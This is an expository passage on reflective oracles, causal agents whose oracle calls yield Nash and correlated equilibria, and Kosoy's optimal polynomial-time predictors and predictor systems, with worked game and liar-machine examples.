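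The proof depends on letting the oracle randomize in a tie. If the oracle had to answer 1 in every tie, a sequence of values could approach p from below with the answer 0 all the way, and its limit would break the rule. If the oracle could answer either 0 or 1 in a tie but could not mix them, the set of permitted answers would not be convex.

Even if we fix the answers to any set of queries in advance, the theorem guarantees an oracle that keeps those answers and is reflective on all other queries. The proof doesn't give a method for computing the oracle's answers or establish how hard they are to compute.

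### A causal agent that makes one call

Let C be the agent's causal counterfactual, as before, and let u be a utility function with rational values between 0 and 1. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and needs to know whether C(1) has higher expected utility than C(0). It cannot run C many times and average the results, since the environment may contain other agents that are doing the same to it. Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a machine E that runs C once for each action and then flips a coin, so that

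E returns 1 with probability (u(C(1)) − u(C(0)) + 1) / 2, and otherwise returns 0.

The difference between two utilities lies between −1 and 1, so this expression lies between 0 and 1, as a probability must. The whole agent is then

A = O(E, 1/2).

The agent never runs E. It passes the description of E to the oracle and does whatever the oracle answers.

The proof that this agent follows CDT starts from the probability that E returns 1, which is (EU(1) − EU(0) + 1) / 2 when averaged over all the randomness in the environment. This is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, and the first reflection condition then makes the oracle answer 1. It is below one half exactly when action 0 is better, and the oracle then answers 0. If the two actions tie, the oracle may give either answer, and both actions are optimal. Conversely, if A always takes a utility-maximizing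 action, then O satisfies the reflection conditions on the query (E, 1/2).

In the example where action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, we can assign $20 a utility of 1 and $15 a utility of 0.75. E then returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. The agent learns from this one call which action is better, but not by how much.

The construction also gives the man in Death in Damascus a mechanism for going to Aleppo 45% of the time, which neither Arntzenius nor Joyce provided. Let action 1 be going to Aleppo, and suppose Death fills in his appointment book by running the man's program A. Rescaling the utilities to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't affect the argument. If the man's probability p of going to Aleppo were below 0.45, Aleppo would be better, so the oracle would always answer 1 and p would be 1. If p were above 0.45, the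 oracle would always answer 0 and p would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so he goes with probability exactly 0.45.

This Death predicts much less accurately than the Death in the story, though. When he runs A, it calls the oracle separately, with fresh randomness, so his book has the right city only 50.5% of the time.

An agent with more than two actions compares action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on, using a machine like E for each pair. Ten actions take nine calls. Wyeth and colleagues point out that estimating every action's expected utility by binary search and picking the largest does not deal with ties. No finite number of digits can show that two actions have exactly equal expected utility.

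### From causal agents to Nash equilibrium

The same construction works for games because player i's counterfactual, Cᵢ, already contains the other players' programs. Each player i has its own utility function and machine Eᵢ, and plays Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, 1/2).

The programs refer to one another in a circle. E₁ runs C₁, which runs A₂, which contains the source code of E₂, which runs C₂, which runs A₁. Yet nothing runs forever, because A₂ makes one oracle call and stops instead of running E₂.

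Let sᵢ be the probability that player i takes action 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the reflection conditions on the players' queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2). Since Cᵢ holds the other players' strategies fixed, Aᵢ is a best response to them exactly when it maximizes expected utility. By the single-agent result, this happens exactly when the oracle satisfies the reflection condition on (Eᵢ, 1/2).

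In Matching Pennies, let heads be action 1, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Heads is worth q to player 1 and tails 1 − q, while to player 2 heads is worth 1 − p and tails p. Then

P(E₁ = 1) = (q − (1 − q) + 1) / 2 = q

P(E₂ = 1) = ((1 − p) − p + 1) / 2 = 1 − p.

The two players together behave like a liar machine. If q were above one half, the oracle would always answer 1 to player 1, so p would be 1. P(E₂ = 1) would then be 0, so the oracle would always answer 0 to player 2 and q would be 0, a contradiction. If q were below one half, p would be 0 and q would be 1, also a contradiction. So q is one half. The oracle can mix its answers to player 2 only if 1 − p is one half, so p is one half as well.

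A program for player 1 with access to a reflective oracle also cannot break every tie in favour of heads while obeying CDT against A₂ and always halting. Such a program would show heads either always or never. If it always showed heads, A₂ would show tails, and heads would not be optimal for player 1. If it never showed heads, A₂ would show heads, and player 1 should have shown heads too.

Every reflective oracle makes the agents play some Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. We can construct one by fixing the oracle's answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities. By the theorem above, these answers are already reflective, and the general existence theorem extends them to all other queries. jessicata calls this correspondence one-to-one, which is a little too strong. Many oracles produce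 the same equilibrium, because an oracle also answers queries about every other machine.

### Building oracles from equilibria

Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues derive oracles from Nash's theorem, at least for limited sets of queries. They consider n queries (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ), where each machine calls the oracle at most B times and only about queries in the same set. The aim is to construct a game whose equilibria give correct answers to all n queries.

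The game has one main player for each query. Main player i takes action 1 with probability xᵢ, which will be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to query i. Action 0 always gives a payoff of pᵢ. Action 1 should give an expected payoff equal to the probability that Mᵢ returns 1. The player then takes action 1 if that probability is above pᵢ and action 0 if it is below pᵢ, as the reflection conditions require.

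That average payoff is hard to arrange. Suppose a machine asks the same question twice and returns 1 only if both answers are 1. If each answer is independently 1 with probability x, the machine returns 1 with probability x². But if the game used the main player's single action for both answers, they would always agree, and the machine would return 1 with probability x. There is another problem when a machine asks about itself. If main player i considered a different action, that would also change the answer Mᵢ receives, when the odds of that answer should stay fixed.

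So each main player gets B copy players, which supply independent answers with the same probability as the main player. Each copy has an auxiliary player, whose payoffs ensure that these probabilities match. The copy scores 1 if its action matches the auxiliary player's. The auxiliary player scores 1 if it plays 0 when the copy plays 1 and the main player plays 0, or if it plays 1 when the copy plays 0 and the main player plays 1. Suppose the main player takes action 1 with probability s and the copy does so with probability r. The auxiliary player then expects r(1 − s) from playing 0 and s(1 − r) from playing 1, and the first is larger exactly when r > s. If r were greater than s, the auxiliary player would play 0 and the copy would match it, so r would be 0 and could not exceed s. If r were less than s, the auxiliary player and the copy would both play 1, so r would be 1 and could not be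 less than s. Therefore r equals s in equilibrium.

The liar machine becomes a three-player game. Its main player gets 1/2 for action 0. For action 1, it gets 1 if its copy plays 0 and nothing if its copy plays 1. In equilibrium, the main player and its copy both play 1 with the same probability x, so action 1 has an expected payoff of 1 − x. The equilibrium is x = 1/2, where both actions have the same expected payoff.

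In general the game has n(2B + 1) players. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will therefore find correct oracle answers for such a set, whereas the fixed-point proof gave no way to find them. The method is inefficient, however. Matching Pennies involves two queries, and each machine runs the opponent's program once for each of its own two actions, so B is 2 and the two-player game becomes a ten-player game.

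### Which equilibrium the players reach

When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. In the earlier example, two drivers score 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Let left be action 1, which driver 1 takes with probability p and driver 2 with probability q. Driver 1's machine returns 1 with probability q, and driver 2's with probability p. Three pairs of oracle answers are consistent.

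| Oracle's answers | Drivers' behavior | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 to both | Both keep left | 1 |
| Always 0 to both | Both keep right | 1 |
| 1 with probability one half, independently | Each picks a side at random | 1/2 |

The drivers have the same programs, utilities and models of the road in every row, and they always follow CDT with correct forecasts. Only the oracle differs, and the reflection conditions don't single out any row. Jessica Taylor's *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* gives a version with a single program, the machine M = O(M, 0.5), which does what the oracle forecasts. An oracle can consistently answer 1 for this machine only with probability 0, 0.5 or 1.

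The oracle can select the worse equilibrium even if both drivers prefer the other one. Suppose that meeting on the left is worth 1 to each driver and meeting on the right only 0.5. An oracle that always answers 0 is still reflective, because each driver correctly expects the other to keep right and would get nothing by moving to the left alone.

The theory explains why causal agents with exact predictions play some equilibrium, but not how they come to play a particular one. Skyrms's deliberators at least start from a shared forecast and revise it, whereas this theory takes the forecasts as given.

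The oracle's answers are also the same for everyone, which is a substantial assumption. If driver 1 consulted an oracle that always answers 1 about the drivers while driver 2 consulted one that always answers 0, each oracle would be right about machines that call it, and the drivers would crash. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about one another. They find it hard to see how assuming a shared oracle could be justified for people, but suggest, speculatively, that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within one mind.

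Some proposals narrow the choice. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, from a May 2015 workshop, adapts trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of equilibrium. The method adds a little noise to the oracle's answers and keeps only those oracles that are limits of reflective oracles for the noisy programs as the noise vanishes. This eliminates equilibria that depend on certain mistakes never happening, but it keeps all three rows of the drivers' table. Garrabrant introduced cooperative oracles, developed with three collaborators. The idea is to choose a consistent oracle whose outcome cannot be improved for one participant without making another worse off. That would rule out random driving and send both drivers left when left is worth more, but it would not choose between left and right when their payoffs are equal.

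### Independent and correlated answers

The proof that causal agents play a Nash equilibrium requires oracle calls to be independent. In a Nash equilibrium, players randomize independently, so if two drivers keep left with probabilities p and q, both keep left with probability pq. The agents also randomize independently, because each one's action is a separate oracle call. If the oracle answered both players in Matching Pennies from a single coin toss, each would still show heads half the time, but the sides would always match and player 1 would always win.

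Independence also limits what anyone can predict about an agent. Another program can learn the exact probabilities of the agent's choices and run the agent's code, but that run makes a new call to the oracle and may produce a different choice. If the seller of boxes and her buyer both relied on the same reflective oracle, for example, she could not predict his choice well enough to profit.

Independent answers make it harder for players to coordinate. Two drivers who each pick a side of the road at random will pick different sides half the time. If both could see the same fair coin toss and let it choose left or right, they would always pick the same side. This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which a player who learns only its own action has no reason to change it.

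Participants in the May 2015 workshop tried to build an oracle for correlated equilibria. They drew the oracle's complete set of answers at random from a joint distribution, so that answers to different queries could depend on one another, and left the agents' causal counterfactuals unchanged. The *MIRIx Stanford report* describes the result as a weaker concept, which it calls a joint Nash equilibrium, in which each agent ignores any correlation between its own action and the actions of others. Suppose the oracle tells driver 1 to keep left and driver 2 to keep right half the time, and does the reverse the other half. Each driver considers only that the other keeps left with probability one half, so each is indifferent between the two sides and obeys. This is a joint Nash equilibrium even though the drivers crash every time.

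Taylor's *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* solves this by having each agent ask instead which action is best under the distribution of everyone's answers, conditional on the answer to that same query. The distribution is reflective if every answer that can occur is correct in this sense. The distribution that makes the drivers crash is not reflective, because when driver 1 receives the answer "left", the other driver is certain to be on the right, so "left" is wrong. A distribution that sends both drivers left 60% of the time and both right 40% of the time is reflective.

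The agent still compares its actions causally, since it holds the other players' answers fixed while it considers each action. Before doing so, it updates its beliefs about those answers given its own answers, much as in the test for ratifiability. Taylor shows that in any normal-form game, the reflective distributions for the players' queries correspond exactly to the correlated equilibria.

This version is narrower than the original. It covers only a finite set of machines that provably halt, and it excludes liar machines by assumption, since no query may depend on how likely its own answers are. But its set of solutions is convex, so any weighted mixture of two reflective distributions is also reflective. Ordinary reflective oracles lack this property. For the machine M = O(M, 0.5), an oracle may answer 1 with probability 0 or 0.5, but not with probability 0.25, their midpoint.

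Taylor wanted convexity because Nash equilibria can jump when the game changes slightly, which makes it hard for an agent to work out how changing its own policy would affect the equilibrium. In a follow-up, *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, she shows that the set of reflective distributions depends on the game's parameters in a way that resembles continuity. The set is never empty and always convex, and the map from parameters to sets has a closed graph. But the drivers now have infinitely many solutions instead of three, because any split of probability between both keeping left and both keeping right is consistent.

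## Predictors with limited computing power

A reflective oracle gives correct answers about the programs that call it, however long those programs take to run. An ordinary program used as a predictor has limited time to answer, so it will make errors. We can require at most that no other program with similar resources makes noticeably smaller errors.

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduces this idea with a bet. A car drives past with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend bets you at 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that about one number in 16 of this size is prime, and you can see that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide this one. Ruling out these divisors raises the probability that it is prime to (1/15.8) · 2 · 3/2 · 5/4, or about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) The bet is favourable at any probability above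 1/11, so you should take it. You would lose, because 7614829 is 271 × 28,099, but the forecast was still reasonable. You had all the information needed to settle the question but not enough time to use it.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced this work, describes Kosoy's framework as more concerned with computational efficiency than Garrabrant's logical inductors, another theory of reasoning with limited powers of deduction.

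### The prediction problem

A distributional estimation problem consists of a function f and, for each size k, a probability distribution over inputs. In this section, f assigns each input a number between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the licence plate example, f(x) is 1 if x is prime, and the distribution for size k might pick a k-digit number at random.

A predictor's accuracy depends on the distribution of questions it receives. For example, checking for small divisors helps with random numbers, but not with products of two large primes.

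A predictor is a program that receives the input x, the size k and a second number j, which measures the computing resources available. Its running time must be at most some polynomial in k and j, such as k² + j³. Raising j gives the predictor more time for questions of the same size. The predictor can also flip coins, and the number of flips must also be at most some polynomial in k and j.

Finally, the predictor may receive advice, a short string that depends on k and j but not on x. Its length must be at most a constant times log k + log j, with logarithms in base 2. If k is 1,000 and j is a million, log k + log j is about 30. Thirty bits can single out one of about a billion alternatives, which is enough to name a good short program but far too little to list the answers for every 1,000-digit number.

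A predictor P is optimal if, for every other predictor Q within these limits,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + δ(k, j),

where the averages run over the random inputs of size k and the predictors' coin flips, and δ belongs to a chosen set of small errors, called the error space. The allowance δ may be different for each rival Q.

If an event has probability p, a forecast of r has an expected squared error of (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when r equals p. So a predictor that is scored by squared error and can't work out the answer does best to report how likely each answer is, given what it can work out.

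The allowance is necessary because a rival program can always contain a table of correct answers for finitely many inputs. No predictor could match every such rival at every size, so the definition concerns only what happens as k and j grow. An error space must contain the sum of any two of its members and every function smaller than a member, so a proof can combine several permitted errors and the result is still permitted. It must also contain at least one function of the form 2 to the power −h(k, j), where h is a polynomial, so that rounding errors of that size do not matter. For problems without the parameter j, the negligible functions, which shrink faster than 1/kᵈ for every d, form an error space. Kosoy's existence theorems need an error space that permits larger errors.

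### A bit that looks random

Cryptography provides an example in which the optimal predictor is very simple. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Many cryptographic systems rely on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist. Suppose h is a one-way function that never gives the same output for two different inputs.

The predictor receives h(x) and r, where x and r are random strings of k bits each. It has to forecast f, which is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, the relevant bits of x are 0 and 1, so f is 1.

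Only one x fits the given h(x), so the answer is determined, and a program with enough time could find it by trying every x. Yet Kosoy shows that a predictor that ignores its input and always forecasts one half is optimal among polynomial-time programs without advice. Its squared error is always 1/4. If another predictor had a mean squared error of 1/4 − γ, we could guess the bit by answering yes with the probability it forecasts, and we would be right with probability at least 1/2 + γ. If that predictor were fast and γ were noticeable, a standard theorem of cryptography would give us a fast way to invert h, so h would not be one-way.

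The same result holds against rivals with advice if h is hard to invert even for programs with advice. Kosoy describes optimal predictors as complementary to pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom process is deterministic but looks random to a program with limited resources, and an optimal predictor computes the probabilities that such a program should assign to the process.

### What optimality implies

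An optimal predictor leaves no pattern in its errors that a similar program could find. Let S be a test, a program within the same limits that reads the input and the forecast and returns a number between −1 and 1. For every such test, the quantity

E[(P(x) − f(x)) · S(x, P(x))]

is close to zero. Kosoy calls this property orthogonality, by analogy with geometry. The line from a point to the nearest point on a plane is perpendicular to every direction in the plane.

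To see why it holds, suppose that a predictor's forecasts of primality tend to be too high for numbers that end in 7, and let S be 1 for those numbers and 0 for others. If the quantity above is c, a new predictor can forecast P − cS. Expanding the square shows that this lowers the mean squared error by at least 2c² − c² = c². If the original predictor is optimal, the improvement is at most δ, so c is at most the square root of δ. The best correction may vary with k and j, but the new predictor can receive it as advice.

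Conversely, a predictor is optimal if no test correlates with its errors by more than a permitted amount. *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* uses a stronger version of orthogonality, in which the test can also read the predictor's coin flips and advice. An agent that acts on a forecast needs this version, because its action depends on the same coin flips and advice as the forecast.

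Optimal forecasts are also calibrated. If a forecaster gives each of 60 people a probability between 70% and 80% of being married, about 42 to 48 of them should be married. In general, let α be the probability that the forecast falls between a and b. Kosoy proves that the average of f over the inputs with such forecasts lies between

a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α),

where ε belongs to the error space. If ε is 0.0001 and a quarter of the forecasts fall in the range, the margin is 0.02. If only one forecast in 2,500 does, the margin is 0.5, which tells us very little. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, since a predictor that forecasts one half for every question about whether a random number is even is perfectly calibrated. It is not optimal, because a program can read the last digit.

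Finally, two optimal predictors for the same problem nearly agree. Suppose that one forecasts 0.4 and the other 0.6 on the same inputs. A third program can run both and average their forecasts. For any numbers p and q,

((p + q)/2 − f)² = ½(p − f)² + ½(q − f)² − ¼(p − q)².

The squared error of the averaged forecast is therefore smaller than the average of the two predictors' squared errors, in this case by 0.01. If the predictors often disagreed by this much, at least one of them would not be optimal. The same argument applies to two runs of one optimal predictor with different coin flips, so its coin flips usually have little effect on its forecast.

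These results let us treat an optimal predictor's outputs much like probabilities or expected values. For example, Kosoy also proves that if two events cannot both happen, adding their forecasts gives a forecast that one of them will happen, within the permitted error.

### Why an optimal predictor exists

An optimal predictor for a single problem is easy to describe. In *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes*, the predictor treats its advice as a program and runs it on the input for j steps. For each k and j, the advice is the program of at most log j bits that gives the smallest mean squared error when run this way. If j is 65,536, for example, the advice is the best of the 131,071 programs of at most 16 bits.

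The advice thus records the result of a search that the predictor may be unable to perform. Comparing the candidates requires knowing f on all inputs of size k, and f may be hard or even impossible to compute. Kosoy interprets advice as the result of a large computation done beforehand, which lets the predictor answer each question quickly.

The proof must still handle a rival Q that runs for more than j steps or uses more than log j bits. Suppose Q at level j, with its advice written into its code, is short and fast enough to be a candidate at level j³. Then the predictor at level j³ does at least as well as Q does at level j. But the definition compares both at level j, where Q may still do better.

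Let e(j) be the predictor's mean squared error at level j. The rival Q leads by at most e(j) − e(j³) at level j, by at most e(j³) − e(j⁹) at level j³, and so on. When we add these bounds, the intermediate terms cancel. Every error lies between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 1 however many levels we include, and Q cannot keep a substantial lead at every level.

The error space has to express this kind of bound. In the 2016 version, δ belongs to it if, for some constant M and polynomial p,

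Σ δ(k, j) / (j log j) ≤ M log log p(k) for every k,

where the sum runs over all j from 2 upwards. The weights 1/(j log j) give each squaring of j about the same importance. The range from 256 to 65,536 counts about as much as the range from 65,536 to its square, roughly 4.3 billion. Raising j to a fixed power moves it only a fixed number of steps along this scale, so giving a predictor polynomially more resources changes its weighted total error very little. The resources that the predictor needs to match its rival may also grow with k, which is why the bound does too.

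*Optimal predictor schemes* proves an earlier existence theorem of this kind for predictors described as circuits. In each case, defining the predictor is simple, but finding an error space in which the theorems still hold is harder.

This error space makes the guarantee weaker than the word "optimal" may suggest. The guarantee limits only a weighted total, so a rival can do much better at a few values of j. The space also contains the function that equals 1 when j is below k¹⁰⁰ and 0 otherwise. The inequality therefore guarantees nothing for j up to any fixed power of k, and is useful only when j grows faster than every polynomial in k.

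### Optimal predictors without advice

A predictor without advice is called uniform, because the same finite program serves every k and j. Kosoy constructs an optimal uniform predictor for any problem in which a uniform program can quickly generate random questions together with approximately unbiased estimates of their answers. Generating such pairs can be much easier than answering a given question. In the one-way function example, we can pick x and r first, then compute the question (h(x) and r) and its answer. Someone given only the question would have to recover information about x to answer it.

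The predictor uses these examples to search for the program that the advice would otherwise supply. If it considers all programs of at most l bits, it generates l⁴ examples, runs each program on all of them and adds up the squared differences between the forecasts and the sample answers. It then runs the program with the smallest total on the real question. With l equal to 16, it tests 131,071 programs on 65,536 examples. This is a standard machine learning method, with short programs as the hypotheses. The resulting predictor is optimal even among predictors that use logarithmic advice.

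Some problems have no optimal uniform predictor. Suppose all questions of size k have the same answer, which is 1 if the k-th program in some list eventually halts and 0 otherwise. A rival with one bit of advice for each k can store the answer. A bit has only two values, so we can replace this rival with two uniform programs, one that always assumes the bit is 0 and one that always assumes it is 1. An optimal uniform predictor would have to do almost as well as both, and therefore almost as well as the rival. It would then be nearly perfect, and we could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

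A predictor with advice does exist for this problem, since it too can store the bit. More advice makes optimal predictors easier to find, but it also strengthens the competing predictors they have to match.

### When the function depends on its predictor

So far, we have fixed f before choosing a predictor. When agents predict one another, each predictor's target depends on the predictors themselves. Kosoy models this with a reflective system, a collection of computations that may each use the source code of predictors for the whole collection.

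Each computation in the system has its own distribution of inputs for every size k and its own function f(x, π), where π is the complete list of predictor programs, with one entry for every combination of computation, k and j. Each entry contains the program's code, including its advice, and the number of coins the program may flip. The computation can run, examine or ignore this code. In *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, the causal counterfactuals of all the players in a game form a reflective system.

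An optimal predictor system is a set of predictors, one for each computation, such that each is optimal given that the computations use the predictors in this set. When we compare one of them with a rival Q, we leave the original predictors in π, so Q may have a smaller error but does not change the function it predicts.

The proof for a single problem fails here because it starts with a function and then picks the best program for it. In a reflective system, picking a different program can change the function. For example, the bounded liar is a computation that outputs 1 exactly when its predictor forecasts less than one half. If the predictor's advice specifies a program that always forecasts 0, the liar outputs 1, and the best program is now one that forecasts 1. If we install that program instead, the liar outputs 0, and the best program is again the one that forecasts 0, so the search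 never settles on a single program.

### Random advice and the fixed point

Kosoy solves this problem by letting the advice be random. For each computation and each k and j, the predictor draws its advice from a probability distribution over short strings. The value to predict is the average of f(x, π) over these draws.

The existence proof resembles the one for reflective oracles. An assignment gives the advice at each level j a probability distribution over the first j bit strings. Each assignment determines what every computation would return on average. The assignment's corrections are the advice distributions that predict these averages with the smallest mean squared error. Kakutani's theorem again guarantees a fixed point, which is an assignment that is among its own corrections.

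The set of corrections is never empty, because each advice distribution covers only finitely many strings, so some error is the smallest. The set is convex because the expected error of a random choice of program is the average of the programs' errors, so choosing between programs tied for the smallest error gives that same error, whatever the probabilities. These ties play the same role as the borderline cases in which a reflective oracle may randomize.

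The proof also needs the corrections to have a closed graph, so it assumes that each computation depends continuously on π. Roughly, this means that for any given input, finitely many of the predictor programs determine the computation's result to any desired precision. A computation may still treat forecasts of 0.49 and 0.50 completely differently, because its average result varies continuously with the probabilities of the advice strings that produce those forecasts.

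A detail of the proof concerns which draw of advice the predictor has to forecast. The draws in π are separate from the one that produces the forecast, so no program can adapt to the particular draws that the computation uses. Let V be the computation's result for one set of draws and v its average over all draws. Then

E[(forecast − V)²] = E[(forecast − v)²] + the variance of V.

The variance is the same for every candidate program, so the program with the smallest error against the random result also best predicts that result's average.

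At the fixed point, each advice distribution is the best available for a function that depends on the whole set of predictors, including the one using that advice. The functions are now fixed, so the earlier argument about levels j, j³ and so on applies. Every reflective system therefore has an optimal predictor system with random advice of logarithmic length. The theorem does not give a way to find the advice.

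### The bounded liar

We can work out the bounded liar's fixed point exactly in a simplified case. Suppose the liar consults its predictor at one level j for each size k, and the programs available at that level are deterministic and can output only multiples of 0.01. Let v be the probability that the liar outputs 1, which is the probability that the predictor forecasts less than one half. The best program outputs the available number closest to v.

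| If v is | The best forecast is | The liar then outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | Always 1 |
| 0.495 | 0.49 or 0.50, equally good | 1 if the forecast is 0.49, and 0 if it is 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Always 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | Always 0 |

Only the second row can be consistent. The advice must have a 0.495 probability of naming a program that outputs 0.49 and a 0.505 probability of naming one that outputs 0.50. The liar then outputs 1 with probability 0.495. Both forecasts miss this value by 0.005, so the two programs are equally good. If programs could output any multiple of a millionth, the forecasts would be 0.499999 and 0.5, and the liar would output 1 with probability 0.4999995.

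The predictor is therefore almost exactly right about a computation designed to contradict it. The reflective oracle handles its own liar machine by answering 0 or 1 with equal probability. The bounded predictor instead randomly forecasts either one half or a number very slightly below it.

The predictor's own coin flips could in principle supply some of this randomness. The theorem uses random advice because a fixed point may need probabilities that a short program can't produce exactly from fair coins in the available time.

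The simplified case describes the fixed point that the proof constructs. The definition of an optimal predictor system is less strict, because its error space allows a large error at a few values of j. If the liar consults its predictor at only one of these values, the forecast there could be badly wrong. A liar that averages its response over many values of j avoids this problem, because its predictor must be accurate for most of them.

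### When fixed advice is enough

Random advice isn't always necessary. The advice has only logarithmic length, so there are polynomially many possible strings. A predictor could instead receive a table of all the strings and their probabilities as fixed advice, and use coin flips to choose one. This introduces only a small rounding error, but the advice then has polynomial rather than logarithmic length.

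*Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* gives a condition under which fixed advice of logarithmic length is enough for a finite reflective system. The condition is a version of the Hölder condition and requires, roughly, that a small mean squared change in the forecasts cause only a small mean squared change in the computations that use them. The proof starts with an optimal predictor system that uses random advice and computes what each computation returns on average. It then gives each predictor the best single advice string for predicting that average. The new predictors are optimal for the old functions, so they nearly agree with the old predictors. The Hölder condition then ensures that replacing the old predictors with the new ones hardly changes the functions, so the new predictors remain optimal.

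The bounded liar violates this condition, since lowering its forecast from 0.5 to 0.499 changes its output from 0 to 1. A liar that returns 1 minus its forecast satisfies the condition, because changing the forecast by 0.001 changes the output by only 0.001. A fixed forecast of 0.5 is exactly right for this computation.

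## Causal players who rely on bounded predictors

A causal player can use a reflective oracle's answer directly as its action. An optimal predictor supplies only estimated utilities, so the player also needs a rule for choosing an action from them. The simplest rule is to always take an action with the highest estimated utility, and a player that follows it is called a strict maximizer. In *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, Kosoy proves that strict maximizers who predict one another reach a bounded form of Nash equilibrium. Most of the proof is devoted to a theorem about a single agent.

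### One agent and its forecasts

Let u(x, a) be the utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a on input x. The agent has a fixed, finite set of actions and an optimal predictor for the utility of each one. It makes all its forecasts with the same coin flips and advice. P(x, a) is the forecast of u(x, a), and M(x) is the action with the highest forecast. If several actions tie, M(x) can be any of them.

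Now let A be any other rule for choosing actions, subject to the same limits on running time and advice as the predictors. Kosoy proves that

E[u(x, M(x))] ≥ E[u(x, A(x))] − δ(k, j),

where the averages run over the inputs of size k, the coin flips and the advice, and δ is the square root of an error that the chosen error space permits. A strict maximizer therefore does about as well, on average, as any rule that a similar program could follow. The rival rule need not use forecasts at all.

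The proof compares forecasts with utilities in a chain:

E[u(x, M(x))] ≈ E[P(x, M(x))] ≥ E[P(x, A(x))] ≈ E[u(x, A(x))].

The middle inequality holds for every input and every draw of coins and advice, because M picks the highest forecast. The two approximations need an argument, since forecasts that are accurate for each action considered separately may be inaccurate for the action that a rule selects.

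Picking the largest of several noisy estimates usually produces an overestimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each forecast is independently 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The higher forecast is 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.55, although the chosen action is worth only 0.5.

Optimal predictors cannot make errors of this kind because of the orthogonality property, under which no test within the same limits correlates noticeably with a predictor's errors. For each action a, one such test returns 1 if the rule chooses a and 0 otherwise. In the example, the overestimate of 0.05 is the sum of the errors' correlations with the two tests, so at least one correlation is 0.025 or more. An optimal predictor can have a correlation that large only if the error space permits an error of at least 0.025², or 0.000625.

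The test for M has to run the predictors for all the actions using the agent's own coin flips and advice, which the stronger version of orthogonality allows. The test stays within the time limit because the number of actions is fixed.

Summing the correlations over all the actions bounds the gap between forecast and utility, first for M and then for A. If no rival could lower a predictor's mean squared error by more than 0.0001, each correlation is at most 0.01. With two actions, each approximation in the chain is off by at most 0.02, so the agent does at most 0.04 worse than A.

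The theorem also limits the agent's losses on particular kinds of input. Suppose a fast program can recognize a quarter of the inputs. One possible rival always takes action a on that quarter and copies the agent on all other inputs. The agent's average loss from not taking a on that quarter is therefore at most 4δ. The agent may still choose badly on a single input, or on a class of inputs that no fast program can recognize.

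### Drawing a computing budget

The theorem compares the agent with its rivals at the same level j of computing resources, but δ need not be small at every level, since the error space limits only a weighted total. In the discussion under *Optimal predictor schemes*, a reader asked how fast j would have to grow with k to guarantee that the error vanishes. Kosoy replied that no such growth rate exists, and that one has to average over j.

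An agent can take that average by drawing its budget j at random. The largest budget it can draw depends on a function φ, which grows without limit as k grows but may do so very slowly. *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes* defines this upper limit, rounded down to a whole number, as

T(k, φ) = 2^((log k)^φ(k)).

Each j from 2 up to this limit has probability proportional to log log(j + 1) − log log j. This spreads log log j almost evenly between 0 and log log T(k, φ), which equals φ(k) · log log k.

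To illustrate the draw, suppose k = 65,536 and φ(k) = 4. Then log k = 16 and log log k = 4.

| Budget j | Probability |
|---|---|
| Up to 2¹⁶, which is k | 1/4 |
| From 2¹⁶ to 2²⁵⁶ | 1/4 |
| From 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 1/4 |
| From 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which is 2 to the power k | 1/4 |

These weights match the error space, so the weighted sum of a permitted error over all levels up to the limit is at most a constant times log log k. The weights add up to φ(k) · log log k, so the weighted average error is at most a constant divided by φ(k). The δ in the theorem is the square root of a permitted error, so its weighted average is at most a constant divided by √φ(k).

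Kosoy then compares this agent with a rule that has a fixed budget for each k. The rule may run for any time polynomial in T(k, φ^(1−ε)), for some ε between 0 and 1, and its advice may be as long as a constant times the logarithm of T(k, φ^(1−ε)). To apply the theorem, Kosoy turns the rule into a rival that exists at every level j. When j is at least T(k, φ^(1−ε)), the rival has the resources to run the rule, and does. At lower levels it always takes the same arbitrary action.

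The agent draws one of those lower levels with probability φ^(1−ε)/φ, or φ^(−ε). At worst it loses the whole utility of 1 each time. Its average shortfall against the fixed-budget rule is therefore at most a constant times

φ^(−ε) + φ^(−1/2).

A smaller ε lets the comparison cover more powerful rules, but the error then vanishes more slowly.

### The players' strategies

A distributional game has fixed players and actions, but its payoffs depend on an input x, drawn from a known distribution for each size k. Every player sees x. Each x gives an ordinary normal-form game. Kosoy treats all these games as one game, in which a strategy is a rule for choosing an action given x and a player's payoff is its average utility over the inputs.

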